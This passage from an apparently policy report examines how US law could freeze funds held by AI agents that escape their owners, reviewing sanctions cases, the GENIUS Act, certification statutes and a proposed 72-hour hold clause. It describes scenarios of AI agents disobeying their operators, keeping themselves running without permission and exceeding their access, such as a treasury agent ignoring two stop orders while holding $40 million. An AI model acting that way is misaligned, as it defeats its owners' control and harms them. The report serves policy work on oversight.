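On balance, the second point helps a drafter. If an agent has sent forty payments in one evening, that is strong evidence that the rest of the money will soon be gone, and anyone can check the payments on a public ledger. Carr accepted that the law could allow an emergency seizure that a judge reviews afterwards, as it does for wiretaps. He added that officials had hardly ever used the wiretap exception in forty years, and that great care would be needed to keep emergency seizures from becoming routine.

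He ruled that OFAC had violated the charity's rights by failing to explain the case against it or give it a chance to respond. He also found that OFAC had acted arbitrarily over legal fees. After three years, OFAC had released $27,040 of the charity's own money to pay lawyers who had asked for $46,000.

His view on vagueness is less clear. The 2009 order dismissed the claim that OFAC's authority was void for vagueness. But in a 2010 order in the same case, *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Dev., Inc. v. Geithner*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio described the earlier ruling as finding the criteria for freezing during an investigation unconstitutionally vague. He probably found the power acceptable as written, but too vague as OFAC had applied it to KindHearts. A loose trigger in a freeze law can therefore be a constitutional problem as well as a practical one.

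The case settled in 2012. According to the Charity & Security Network, the Treasury agreed to take KindHearts off its list and pay the charity's legal fees, and KindHearts could pay its debts and give what remained to approved charities.

### What the Ninth Circuit added

The other ruling came from a higher court, the federal appeals court for the western states, and concerned a charity in Oregon. In February 2004 federal and state agents searched the charity's office with a warrant while investigating tax and money-laundering offences. The next day, OFAC announced that it had blocked the charity's assets, without a warrant or prior notice, while it carried out its own investigation. It listed the charity as a terrorist supporter that September. The charity asked repeatedly for an explanation and finally got a letter setting out three reasons in February 2008.

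Graber (2012), in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury*, wrote for a three-judge panel that reached a mixed result:

- **Evidence:** Substantial evidence supported two of OFAC's three reasons, so the listing stood.
- **Notice:** OFAC could rely on classified information, but it had not given constitutionally adequate notice, as Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep't of Treasury* (2011) records. The charity lost on this point anyway, because better notice would not have changed the outcome.
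- **Warrant:** OFAC should have obtained a warrant before seizing the assets of an American organisation inside the United States. The panel sent the case back to the lower court to decide what remedy, if any, was available.

After the government asked for a rehearing, the panel added a footnote limiting the warrant ruling to OFAC's original listing of an American organisation located in the United States. The judges did not decide whether OFAC needs a warrant to list foreign organisations, or for later orders against the same target. They said a warrant need not specify every detail of every asset, which matters for a wallet whose contents change by the minute. According to the Charity & Security Network, the government decided in June 2012 not to take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling stands in the western states.

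These rulings would protect the protest group well, since its organisers would object to a freeze and could insist on a warrant. They matter less for the freight company, whose duty manager wants the official to freeze the wallet, because no warrant is needed when an owner consents to a seizure. The difficult cases are those where nobody can prove ownership overnight, or where the agent has mixed its owner's money with other people's.

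A warrant would also raise the standard of proof. OFAC claimed reasonable suspicion, while the Ohio court required probable cause to believe both that the charity met the executive order's criteria and that a foreign national had an interest in its assets. In the freight company's case, a judge could easily refuse to find probable cause for a runaway agent while theft and a software fault looked just as likely. The manager's evidence would probably be enough if the trigger required only that the money had moved against the owner's wishes, but that trigger would also cover ordinary theft.

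### Code that nobody owns

A third case concerned whether something can be frozen when nobody owns it. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hide where money came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, say 100 ether, in a shared pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw the same amount to a different address. If thousands of people use the pool, outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits.

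Tornado Cash's developers could at first update its pool programs. In 2020 they permanently removed everyone's power to change or delete the programs, in an event with more than 1,100 participants. OFAC blocked Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Six users sued. Some had used it for harmless reasons, and one had wanted to give money to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

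In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled for the Tornado Cash users (Willett, 2024). IEEPA permits the blocking of "property", which the court read as something that can be owned, based on dictionaries, earlier cases and OFAC's own regulations. It reasoned that ownership requires at least some control, including the power to keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools, so the court held that the programs are not property. The court noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

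The government also argued that the programs were contracts, like a vending machine's standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it, but nobody could unplug these programs, so there was no other party to a contract. He also rejected the argument that they were services, because they are tools that other people use to provide a service. He acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's reach and said fixing them was a job for Congress.

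The ruling changes little for most AI-controlled funds. The tokens in the freight company's wallet are plainly property, because the company owns them and the agent only holds a key. Money that an agent earned for itself would probably count too, since property only has to be capable of being owned, even if no one owns it today. But the Act would still require a foreign national to have an interest in that money. The court expressly left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, so the ruling gives no guidance on whether a runaway agent could be one.

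Suppose the treasury agent deposited the manufacturer's $40 million in a program that nobody can change, and the program paid a server company $50,000 a day. Under Willett's reading in the Tornado Cash ruling, OFAC could not block the program. The ruling does not decide whether OFAC could block the coins inside it. Willett wrote in passing that nobody can control the ether deposited in the pools, and a lawyer could cite that to argue that coins are not property while they are in such a program. They probably are property, because each Tornado Cash depositor holds a password that entitles the holder to withdraw a fixed sum, and the manufacturer never gave up its claim to the $40 million.

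A stablecoin's issuer could still block the program's address without settling these questions. If the address were a shared pool, blocking it would also freeze the money of everyone else in the pool. If the money were ether, nobody could block it.

Willett suggested, however, that a program can be owned if someone can still update it, and Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) notes that upgradable designs may therefore remain within OFAC's reach. This is awkward for a freeze aimed at loss of control, because OFAC would have something to block if the developer kept an off switch but might not if the developer destroyed it. A drafter could avoid this problem by applying the freeze to the tokens and to the agent's ability to move them, so that no one has to decide who owns the software.

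### Can officials manage without an AI trigger?

Officials have other ways to stop a transfer, none of which requires a finding that an AI system is out of control.

The most established tool is a court warrant. A judge can let federal prosecutors seize money traceable to many crimes, including wire fraud and hacking, if they show probable cause. Prosecutors can then bring a civil case against the money itself, so they don't need a suspect. The government usually aims to take ownership of the money, which goes further than a freeze, but an innocent owner can claim it back.

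The second is the "lawful order" in the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law that President Trump signed in July 2025. An American issuer will have to be technically able to freeze its tokens, and must do so when it receives such an order. To qualify, an order must meet these conditions:

- It is "final and valid", under federal law, and comes from a court or from a federal agency acting within its statutory powers.
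- It requires the issuer to seize, freeze, burn (destroy) or prevent the transfer of stablecoins it has issued.
- It identifies the stablecoins or accounts with "reasonable particularity".
- It is open to review or appeal.

These are good conditions for a freeze. A list of addresses would satisfy the third, unlike the Canadian instruction that left banks to work out who was protesting. But the GENIUS Act only creates a way to deliver orders, so an official still needs another law to issue one. A company might also argue that a 72-hour emergency freeze is provisional and therefore not "final", so a freeze law should state that its temporary orders count as final. The GENIUS Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

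The third doesn't exist yet. In its March 2026 report, the Treasury asked Congress to consider a "hold law" for digital assets that would protect institutions legally if they held assets involved in suspected illegal activity during a short investigation. The Treasury thinks the law would be particularly useful for stablecoins, and wants Congress to consider consumer protection and openness about when assets are frozen. Holding would be voluntary, so the government would gain no power to order it.

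Together these points make a respectable case against a new AI trigger. Money that an agent takes from strangers is probably stolen, and judges already know how to deal with theft. Owners who lose control of an agent will usually ask for help, so officials rarely need to override anyone. A warrant names particular property and comes from someone with no stake in the result, whereas any new emergency power can be stretched, as Canada's was. If the existing tools cover nearly all cases, the rest may not justify that risk.

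The argument is weakest on speed. Suppose the freight company's agent took three hours to move its first $300,000. At that rate, the other $900,000 would be gone by nine on Sunday morning. A prosecutor with a judge on call might get a warrant before then, but the duty manager would first have to find the prosecutor, who would then have to write a sworn account of events that nobody yet understands. A hold law would help, since the issuer could act first. But the issuer would still have to decide whether to believe a caller it doesn't know, who says she represents the owner of a wallet whose key someone else is using.

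Attribution gets harder with every transfer. Software can trace payments across a blockchain, but according to the Treasury's report, its conclusions are often probabilistic, its coverage has gaps, and confidence falls once money crosses from one blockchain to another. If investigators are 90% sure of each link and the links are independent, they are 59% sure after five transfers (0.9 to the power of five) and below 50% after seven. Institutions also have no uniform standard for recording this evidence, and some save screenshots. Transfer patterns can mislead too. Launderers often use a "peel chain", moving a large balance from address to address and sending off small sums along the way, but an AI agent that changed its address after each purchase would leave the same trail.

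A civil case can proceed without a suspect because it is brought against the money. The lack of a suspect is still an obstacle for OFAC, which needs a foreign person, and in practice for prosecutors, who have trouble showing what crime took place when they do not know who committed it.

None of these tools covers a loss that involves no crime. Of the three explanations for the freight company's losses, only theft is clearly criminal. A software fault usually isn't, and a runaway agent might not be either, because theft and fraud require a person with a guilty intention and software is not a person in law. The hold law has the same limit because it would cover only "suspected illegal activity". In the treasury agent's case, the manufacturer could prove everything that happened, including the two orders its agent received and did not obey, and a prosecutor would still have no crime to name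 in the warrant application.

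## Terrorism, nuclear accidents and bank failures: events an official must certify

Where there is no crime to act on, Congress could name an event and choose an official to certify that it has happened. Three US statutes already do this, though none freezes money. Certifying an "act of terrorism" changes how insurance claims work, certifying an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" makes it easier to sue over a reactor accident, and certifying systemic risk lets the government protect a failed bank's largest depositors. At least one real event has resembled what the drafters of each statute had in mind. Officials appear to have certified only systemic risk, and in 2008 they stretched the meaning of that provision to do so.

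### An "act of terrorism" in insurance law

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers could not estimate what another attack would cost, and Congress feared that they would drop cover for terrorism or charge far more for it. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires them to offer the cover to businesses, and the government shares very large losses. According to the current text, in U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, an event is an act of terrorism only if the Treasury Secretary certifies that:

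- it was violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure;
- it caused damage in the United States, or to certain aircraft, ships or diplomatic premises abroad;
- "an individual or individuals" committed it in an effort to coerce American civilians or the US government.

The certification is part of the definition. Even if the president and the police both call a bombing terrorism, it is not an act of terrorism under this law until the Treasury Secretary certifies it. The last condition also requires a human with a motive, so if an AI agent shut down a power station on its own initiative, the Secretary could not certify the event, however much damage it did.

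The Secretary may not certify an event unless it costs property and casualty insurers more than $5 million in total. The Act counts workers' compensation toward that minimum but excludes health and life insurance, so an attack that sent hundreds of people to hospital but damaged few buildings could fall short. It also excludes burglary and theft insurance, so if the same minimum applied to runaway AI agents, the emptying of a company's wallet would probably not count. Even after certification, the government pays nothing unless the industry's losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a year, up from $100 million in 2015.

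The Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security but makes the decision alone and cannot delegate it. No court may review a certification or a refusal to certify. Until 2015, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General also had to agree to a certification.

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Barack Obama called the attack an act of terror the next day, but the Treasury never certified it, most likely because of the $5 million floor. Health insurers paid many of the hospital bills, and those payments did not count toward the floor. The insured damage to property and businesses was probably too small to reach it alone.

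The lack of a certification affected claims in ways that had little to do with the purpose of the law. Insurers commonly write separate exclusions for certified and uncertified terrorism. Suppose two shops on the same street suffered the same damage:

- The first shop had declined terrorism cover, so its policy excluded certified acts. Since nobody had certified the bombing, the exclusion did not apply, and the ordinary property cover would pay.
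- The second shop had paid extra for cover against certified acts, but its policy excluded every other kind of terrorism. Its insurer could refuse to pay.

The program would not have paid out federal money, because the losses were far below the $100 million it required at the time. But policyholders and insurers still needed to know whether a certification was coming, and the law set no deadline for deciding or for announcing that a decision was under consideration.

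In 2015 Congress ordered the Treasury to write certification rules that included a timeline, probably in large part because of the Boston Marathon bombing. The Treasury finished the rules, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program; Certification*, in December 2016. Once the Secretary starts a review, the Treasury has 30 days to tell the public. It must then publish an update within another 30 days and at least every 60 days after that until the Secretary decides, according to the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Public communication*. The Treasury must announce the decision within five business days, according to FindLaw.

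These rules would have helped the Boston shops only if the Secretary had begun a review. They set no deadline for starting or finishing one, and the Treasury may announce that it is not reviewing an event but does not have to. Businesses could therefore hear nothing again after another attack like the one in Boston. Silence would cause more trouble with a freeze, because the freight company's duty manager would need to know within hours whether to look for help elsewhere.

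### An "extraordinary nuclear occurrence"

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a system of insurance and government guarantees to compensate people harmed by nuclear accidents. The system was worth $560 million by 1979, but in many states a victim still had to prove that the power company had been negligent. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (1979), Congress removed this obstacle in 1966, but only for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", because insurers feared nuisance suits over trivial leaks.

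If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission determines that an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" has happened, defendants can no longer argue that they were not at fault or that the victim was partly to blame. Victims also get at least three years to sue after they discover an injury and its cause. They must still prove the injury, its cause and the amount of their damages.

The statute requires both a "substantial" release of radioactive material or radiation beyond the plant's boundary and "substantial" damage to people or property there. Congress told the Commission to write criteria for each use of "substantial", and *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), gives specific figures.

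Criterion I covers the release. The quickest way to meet it is a projected radiation dose to someone off the site of more than 20 rems to the whole body, 30 to the thyroid or 60 to the skin. (An American receives roughly a third of a rem a year from natural sources.) The criterion is also met if at least 100 square metres of land outside the plant is contaminated above listed levels.

Criterion II covers the damage, and any one of these findings is enough:

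- Within 30 days, five or more people off the site die or go to hospital with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person suffers at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more in damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

The Commission set these damage figures in 1968 and has not changed them. Prices have risen roughly ninefold since then, so an accident needs to do far less real damage today to reach $5 million. A freeze law with a fixed damage threshold would also become easier to trigger as prices rose, unless its drafters linked the threshold to inflation.

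The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has five members when fully staffed, decides whether an extraordinary nuclear occurrence has happened. It can start a determination on its own initiative or at the request of an affected person or the power company. If it still lacks enough information after a week, it publishes a notice asking the public for evidence. If it doesn't then find within 90 days that an extraordinary nuclear occurrence happened, the regulation treats the event as not being one, unless the Commission publishes an extension. Congress barred courts from reviewing the result.

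### Three Mile Island against the criteria

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had the most serious accident at any licensed American nuclear plant up to that time. The accident heavily damaged the reactor, released some radioactive gas and frightened people across the country. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and many others left on their own. In NRC's *Determination* (1980), the Commission agreed that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance" but found that it did not meet the legal definition.

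Commission staff made assumptions that favoured a finding. They added a margin for measurement error and imagined a person who somehow moved to wherever the radiation was strongest for the whole accident. Even the doses projected this way were well below Criterion I:

| Dose | Level in Criterion I | At Three Mile Island | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body, upper bound from measurements | 20 rems | About 1.4 rems | 14 times too low |
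| Skin, upper bound from measurements | 60 rems | About 9 rems | 6.6 times too low |
| Most exposed real person, probable dose | 20 rems | About 0.075 rem | About 270 times too low |

A second set of estimates, calculated from what had escaped from the reactor, were 4 to 25 times too low. Upper bounds for ground contamination, based on measurements, were 100 to 1,000 times too low.

Lawyers for people suing over the accident proposed a more extreme case. If a small child had stood at the plant's boundary and moved to stay downwind for all 43 days on which radioactive iodine escaped, they argued, the dose to the child's thyroid could have reached the criterion. The Commission refused to base a finding on a scenario that could not have happened. It said it would not treat the figures as rigid, and would have found the criterion met if a reasonable scenario had produced doses in the tens of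 rems. An extreme worst case could rule an event out if even that estimate was too low, but a finding that the criterion was met required realistic evidence.

This rule would also work well for AI. An official who wanted to freeze the protest fund could imagine a chain of misfortunes through which any spending agent would cause a catastrophe. Under the Commission's approach, she could use such a chain to show that an event was harmless even at its worst, but not to prove that it was dangerous.

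The damage criterion was much harder to apply, and the Commission made no finding on it. In July 1979, its staff thought evacuation costs might reach $5 million, depending on how broadly they read the categories of damage. The lawsuits also claimed mental suffering, lost business and falling house prices. The Commission doubted that Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation, but it did not need to decide, because the release had already failed the test.

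The drafters had tried to prevent this kind of mismatch by setting the radiation levels so low that, according to the regulation, an accident was "extremely unlikely" to cause substantial damage without exceeding them. Three Mile Island undermined that assumption because much of the loss came from people leaving for fear of what the reactor might do next. The Commission acknowledged that an even worse accident could cause a widespread evacuation but very little radiation. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the criteria reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable radiation.

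Whether this was a missed event depends on what Congress intended. The Commission read the legislative history as concerned mainly with sudden releases that contaminated people and property, which would make the refusal correct. Victims could still claim from the $560 million under ordinary state law. But if Congress wanted to help the neighbours of any nuclear accident that seriously disrupted their lives, the trigger failed in the most obvious case it was meant to cover. A freeze law would face the same difficulty if it required an agent both to copy itself to outside servers and to cause a stated loss. The treasury agent has put $40 million out of its owner's reach without copying itself anywhere, so the law would not cover it, whatever the size of the loss.

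The precise numbers did not produce a quick decision either. The Commission wanted objective tests so that it could apply them soon after an accident, and by July 1979 its staff believed that Criterion I was not satisfied. The Commission made its final determination on 16 April 1980, 385 days after the accident. First, it appointed a staff panel, held a public hearing in Harrisburg, took comments on the panel's report and extended its own deadline, most recently in NRC's *Determination of Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (1980). That process was reasonable for a question about lawsuits that would run for years, but it would be too slow to protect money that an AI agent could spend over a weekend. A freeze law would therefore have to put most of these steps after the first order.

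The Commission said that Three Mile Island showed the need to re-examine the criteria, and it had begun to do so. Its staff later proposed withdrawing the changes, according to the NRC. In October 2000 the Commission rejected a petition from the consumer group Public Citizen to declare the accident an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Public Citizen complained in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) that it had waited since 1979 for the answer.

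### The systemic risk exception

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over and must normally settle its affairs in whatever way costs the deposit insurance fund least. The fund covers deposits of up to $250,000, so depositors with more than that may lose some of their money. Congress imposed the least-cost rule in 1991, after a costly decade in which regulators had kept weak banks open, with an exception for failures that threatened the wider economy.

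The definition has two parts. Following the least-cost rule must be likely to have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability", and the action officials propose must avoid or reduce those effects. The law sets no minimum bank size or loss. The finding is a prediction, so officials do not have to wait for damage to occur.

Congress instead relied on requiring several officials to agree. At least two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing, and the Treasury Secretary then decides in consultation with the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures*, the Secretary must document the decision and notify the relevant committees of Congress within three days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review the decision.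 Banks must repay any loss to the fund through a special charge. In 2026 Congress also required the failed bank's regulator to report on how it had supervised the bank.

#### 2008 and 2009

Officials first used the exception in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. The Congressional Research Service counts five uses:

- a partial guarantee of $312 billion of Wachovia's assets, to help Citigroup buy the failing bank;
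- a partial guarantee of $306 billion of Citigroup's own assets;
- a similar offer covering $118 billion of Bank of America's assets;
- a program that guaranteed new debt and some large deposits at any bank that did not opt out;
- a plan to support the sale of old loans.

In its 2010 review, GAO counted only three formal determinations, presumably because officials never completed the Bank of America guarantee and never took the loan plan beyond a pilot. The Wachovia guarantee did not go ahead either, because Wells Fargo made a competing offer that needed no FDIC help.

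None of the five involved a bank that the FDIC had taken over. Officials used a tool meant for winding up failed banks to support open banks, including healthy ones. GAO had doubts about both the law and its effects. The full title of GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) refers to "opportunities" to clarify the provision. American Banker's *GAO Questions Systemic Risk Exception* reports GAO's warning that large institutions might manage their risks less carefully if they came to expect rescues. GAO also said the rescues had strengthened the belief that some institutions were too big to fail.

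The officials had a serious defence, because banks were close to collapse, the statute's words about financial stability described the situation accurately, and letting the crisis spread would probably have cost far more than the guarantees. Of the measures that took effect, only the deposit guarantee lost money. But if a trigger specifies only the danger and not the kind of case, it can seem to permit any measure that might reduce the danger. Congress agreed that officials had gone too far, or at least did not want them to do it again. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over, and created separate authority for debt guarantee programs.

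#### One weekend in March 2023

The narrower version was first used 13 years later. Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest US bank, had grown rapidly on large deposits from technology companies and their investors. Most of these deposits were above the insurance limit. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday 10 March 2023, and New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, the twenty-ninth largest, on Sunday 12 March. That Sunday, both boards unanimously recommended the exception, and the Treasury Secretary invoked it separately for each bank.

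GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) reports that the whole process took roughly two days. In that time, FDIC and Federal Reserve staff tracked withdrawals from other banks, questioned market participants and companies, and assembled six grounds for their recommendation. Treasury staff separately analyzed the banks' public filings and heard from outsiders such as asset managers.

Several features of the case made this speed possible. The supervisors already held detailed data on the banks, and their staff were used to working together. State regulators had closed both banks, so depositors could not withdraw more money while officials deliberated, and officials did most of this while other banks were shut for the weekend. The certifiers also had to agree only on a prediction and did not have to prove what had caused the run.

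An official dealing with a runaway wallet would have few of these advantages. Blockchains operate through weekends, and the official may never have seen the agent before. But a freeze law could copy the way the banks were closed. One regulator in each state first stopped the withdrawals, and several national bodies then took two days to make the more consequential decision. In the freight company's case, a stablecoin issuer's brief hold on the addresses could serve the same purpose as the closure.

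The decision remains debatable. The FDIC estimated that protecting the large depositors cost its fund $16.7 billion, which it recovered by charging 110 banks that had not failed. GAO found that the action probably helped prevent further instability, since withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week, but it acknowledged that nobody can know what would have happened without it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the two failures, in isolation, posed little risk to the financial system, and that officials with broad powers may act before anyone has shown the need. A trigger that depends on a prediction allows officials to act early, but it makes their mistakes hard to prove, because the absence of a crisis can mean either that they prevented one or that none was coming.

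### Single and multiple certifiers

The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide alone after consulting two colleagues, much as the terrorism insurance law now lets the Treasury Secretary decide. The three statutes give less support than might be expected to the argument that more people should have to agree before the government takes such a step, and to the reply that getting their agreement would take too long.

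Three Mile Island shows more clearly how precise criteria and a single certifying body can leave a trigger unused. The Commission could be confident of its answer because the criteria were specific numbers, but it could not consider harm they left out. Boston fits less neatly because in 2013 the Treasury Secretary still needed two other officials to agree. The obstacle there was probably the law's minimum for losses, which a single certifier could not have lawfully ignored either. If the law sets no deadline, a certifier who acts alone can also leave a question open indefinitely without having to explain the delay.

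In the 2023 bank failures, two boards, a cabinet secretary and a president reached a decision in a weekend, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, acting alone, took more than a year to reach its decision. One case is weak evidence of how several certifiers would usually perform, and both boards wanted the same result. Protecting depositors is also easier to agree on than freezing an account, since the banks that would bear the cost did not take part in the decision. Still, the comparison suggests that hearings, comment periods and the kind of finding required affect speed more than the number of certifiers.

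Requiring more officials to certify an event reduces wrongful approvals but can also block justified freezes. Suppose that each official, acting alone, would wrongly approve a stretched use of a power 20% of the time. If three officials must agree and their mistakes are independent, they would approve it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Under the same assumption, if each official would correctly approve a freeze in a real emergency 90% of the time, all three would do so only 73% of the time.

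In 2008 the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were prone to the same mistakes because they saw the same markets collapsing, relied on much of the same information and would all have shared the blame for a depression. If all three always reach the same conclusion, the chance of wrongly approving a use that stretches the statute stays at 20%, however many of them sign. None of them was responsible for checking whether the statute permitted a program for healthy banks. GAO did check, but its review came in April 2010, after officials had used the power.

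An additional certifier would therefore add more protection with different information or a different responsibility. For the freight company's wallet, a second cabinet secretary reading the same briefing would add little. A judge who had to be satisfied that the agent had disobeyed its operator might add a good deal, even if the judge saw the evidence only a day or two after the first order. A judge would not help in a case like Three Mile Island, where the wording of the trigger excluded much of the harm, because an honest judge would have to give the same answer as the Commission.

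## A trigger clause built from the cases

Most of the laws and bills described so far would be poor triggers for a freeze because they depend on how much harm an event has caused or threatens. When an official has to act, an agent that refuses to return its owner's money may not yet have caused any harm that qualifies under them. The table compares the four AI definitions with five older powers, and its last two columns show how each AI definition applies to the six test cases.

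| Law or bill | What the trigger depends on | Who decides | Proof required | Loss-of-control candidates covered | Knight Capital and the protest fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm already done, or deception of the developer | The developer | None stated | None clearly; Hugging Face doubtful | Excludes both |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Harm already done | The company, then a regulator | Reasonable likelihood of a causal link | Hugging Face; probably the treasury agent | Covers an AI version of Knight; could reach the fund after a malfunction |
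| AI Kill Switch Act | The system's behaviour, or 10 deaths or $100 million | Secretary of Homeland Security | None stated | Treasury agent; strangers' accounts unclear; testing exclusion probably removes the other two | Covers an AI version of Knight; excludes the fund on a fair reading |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion | A federal judge | Probably preponderance | None | Excludes both |
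| Canada's Emergencies Act | Threat of serious violence that no other law can handle | The cabinet | Reasonable grounds | – | – |
| US sanctions law | Foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the property | The president, then the Treasury | None in the statute | – | – |
| Terrorism insurance | Violent act by a person, and $5 million in insured losses | Treasury Secretary | None stated | – | – |
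| Nuclear accidents | Listed levels of radiation and damage | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None stated | – | – |
| Systemic risk exception | Predicted harm to the economy | Two boards and the Treasury Secretary | None stated | – | – |

The older powers suggest a pattern, though five laws are too few to prove one. The two that set precise figures, for terrorism and nuclear accidents, went unused when events came close to what their drafters had in mind. Officials stretched two of the powers that describe a danger in general terms: the systemic risk exception in 2008 and, if the Canadian court rulings so far are right, the Emergencies Act.

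Only two of the AI definitions, those in SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act, depend on whether a system escaped the people in charge of it. SB 53 adds a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the Kill Switch Act's wording on shutdown does not make clear whose instruction counts.

### The clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report. No government, company or campaign group has proposed it. It avoids the term "loss of control", which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies to situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" a general-purpose AI. An official using that definition in an emergency would first have to decide how much oversight is adequate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) found no settled meaning for the term in other safety-critical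 industries either.

An authorised official may order a hold of up to 72 hours on specified assets if she has reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. An identified AI system, or several acting together, can move the assets without a person approving each transfer.
2. Either (a) the owner of the assets, or someone the owner has put in charge of the system, has told it to stop moving the assets or to return them, and it has not promptly obeyed; or (b) the official has published a notice and made reasonable enquiries, and no such person has come forward within 24 hours.
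3. The system can still move the assets.
4. The assets are worth at least $250,000, or the system is using them to do something likely to cause death, serious injury or serious damage, or to keep itself running without anyone's permission. Under 2(b), the value of the assets is not enough on its own.

She may not make the order, and must lift one already made, if the evidence shows that:

5. The owner, or someone the owner has put in charge, can promptly stop the system by ordinary means.
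6. A person is using the system as a tool to do what it is doing.
7. The assets are paying for lawful political activity, even if other people involved break the law. This does not apply if the owner asked for the hold.

### What each element is for

An official can identify the system by the addresses it uses and what it has done. She does not need to know which model it runs on, what that model cost to train or who developed it, which are the kinds of details SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act depend on. The clause includes "several acting together" because of the 1,200 agents that shared a message board. METR found several coordinators among them, one of which handed out about a tenth of the assignments while it was active. An official could not have worked out overnight which agent was responsible for what.

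The order has to list the assets. Canada's did not, so banks had to guess which customers were protesters. Authorities can also use a list of addresses to work out which companies to contact. Stablecoin issuers are the obvious choice, but the *Whitepaper (Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk)* (2026) points out that exchanges and custodians can also restrict accounts, and that the administrators of "wrapped" assets can suspend transfers or redemptions. A wrapped asset is a token on one blockchain that stands for a coin on another. A freeze might therefore still affect an agent that swapped its stablecoins for wrapped bitcoin, although it would not affect one holding bitcoin directly.

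Element 2 deals with the treasury agent and whose orders count. Only the owner's side can give the instruction, so a police order to stop paying for buses would not satisfy it. Drafters should not borrow the EU's terms here. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, "operator" includes importers and distributors, who should not be able to give orders about a customer's money, and "deployer" leaves out people who use an AI system privately. Cancelling a login should count as an instruction to stop, since that is what the freight company's duty manager did.

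The second branch of element 2 covers an agent whose owner has vanished or never existed. It is the most dangerous part of the clause, because it could be used against protest organisers who may stay anonymous. To limit that danger, the official must show that the agent is causing serious harm or keeping itself running without permission, however much money it holds. The organisers could also answer the notice through a lawyer who has met them and can confirm, without naming them, that they control the agent. A message signed with the wallet's key would be simpler, but a runaway agent holds that key and could sign the message itself. The 24-hour wait gives an agent that reads the notice time to swap its tokens and escape the freeze, but without it officials could freeze anonymous owners' funds before the owners could reply.

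The value in element 4 has to be far below the figures in the AI laws. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53's figures are consistent with the most severe tier of China's natural disaster plan, which suits a law about disasters. But the paper also describes loss of control as an AI evading its creators and acquiring resources, and a freeze is meant to interrupt that stage, before a disaster happens. OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026) puts agents' known crypto payments at tens of millions of dollars, so a $100 million floor would exceed all of them combined.

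Even a low floor would miss some agents. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a very active agent might use about $75 of computing a day. At that rate, $250,000 would keep one running for about nine years, and $10,000 would last more than four months. Element 4 can therefore be met below the floor if the agent pays to keep itself running. The floor should also rise with inflation, unlike the nuclear damage figures.

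Elements 5 to 7 exclude cases that only resemble a runaway agent. Element 5 excludes Knight Capital and cases where a bank can block a card. Element 6 leaves AI-assisted crime to the police. If an official orders a hold and then learns that a thief has the key, she should have a day to hand the case to prosecutors before lifting the hold, so that the money can't leave while they write a warrant application. Element 7 avoids the Canadian exemption's loose phrase "in conjunction with", and its last sentence stops a disobedient agent from protecting stolen money by donating it to a political party.

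### The clause on the six test cases

The treasury agent easily meets the clause because it can move $40 million, has ignored two orders from the treasurer, and still holds the keys. No exclusion applies, since nobody is directing the agent and the treasurer cannot stop it without risking the money.

The clause does not cover the other three candidates because they fail element 1. Claude Mythos 5, the agent that used strangers' accounts and the agents that broke into Hugging Face held no assets that anyone could have frozen. Nobody should therefore use the clause as a general definition of loss of control. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also taken a customer's wallet, the customer could have demanded the money back, and the official would not have needed to find OpenAI first. But most attacks of that kind have a criminal behind them, so element 6 might well have sent the case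 to the police.

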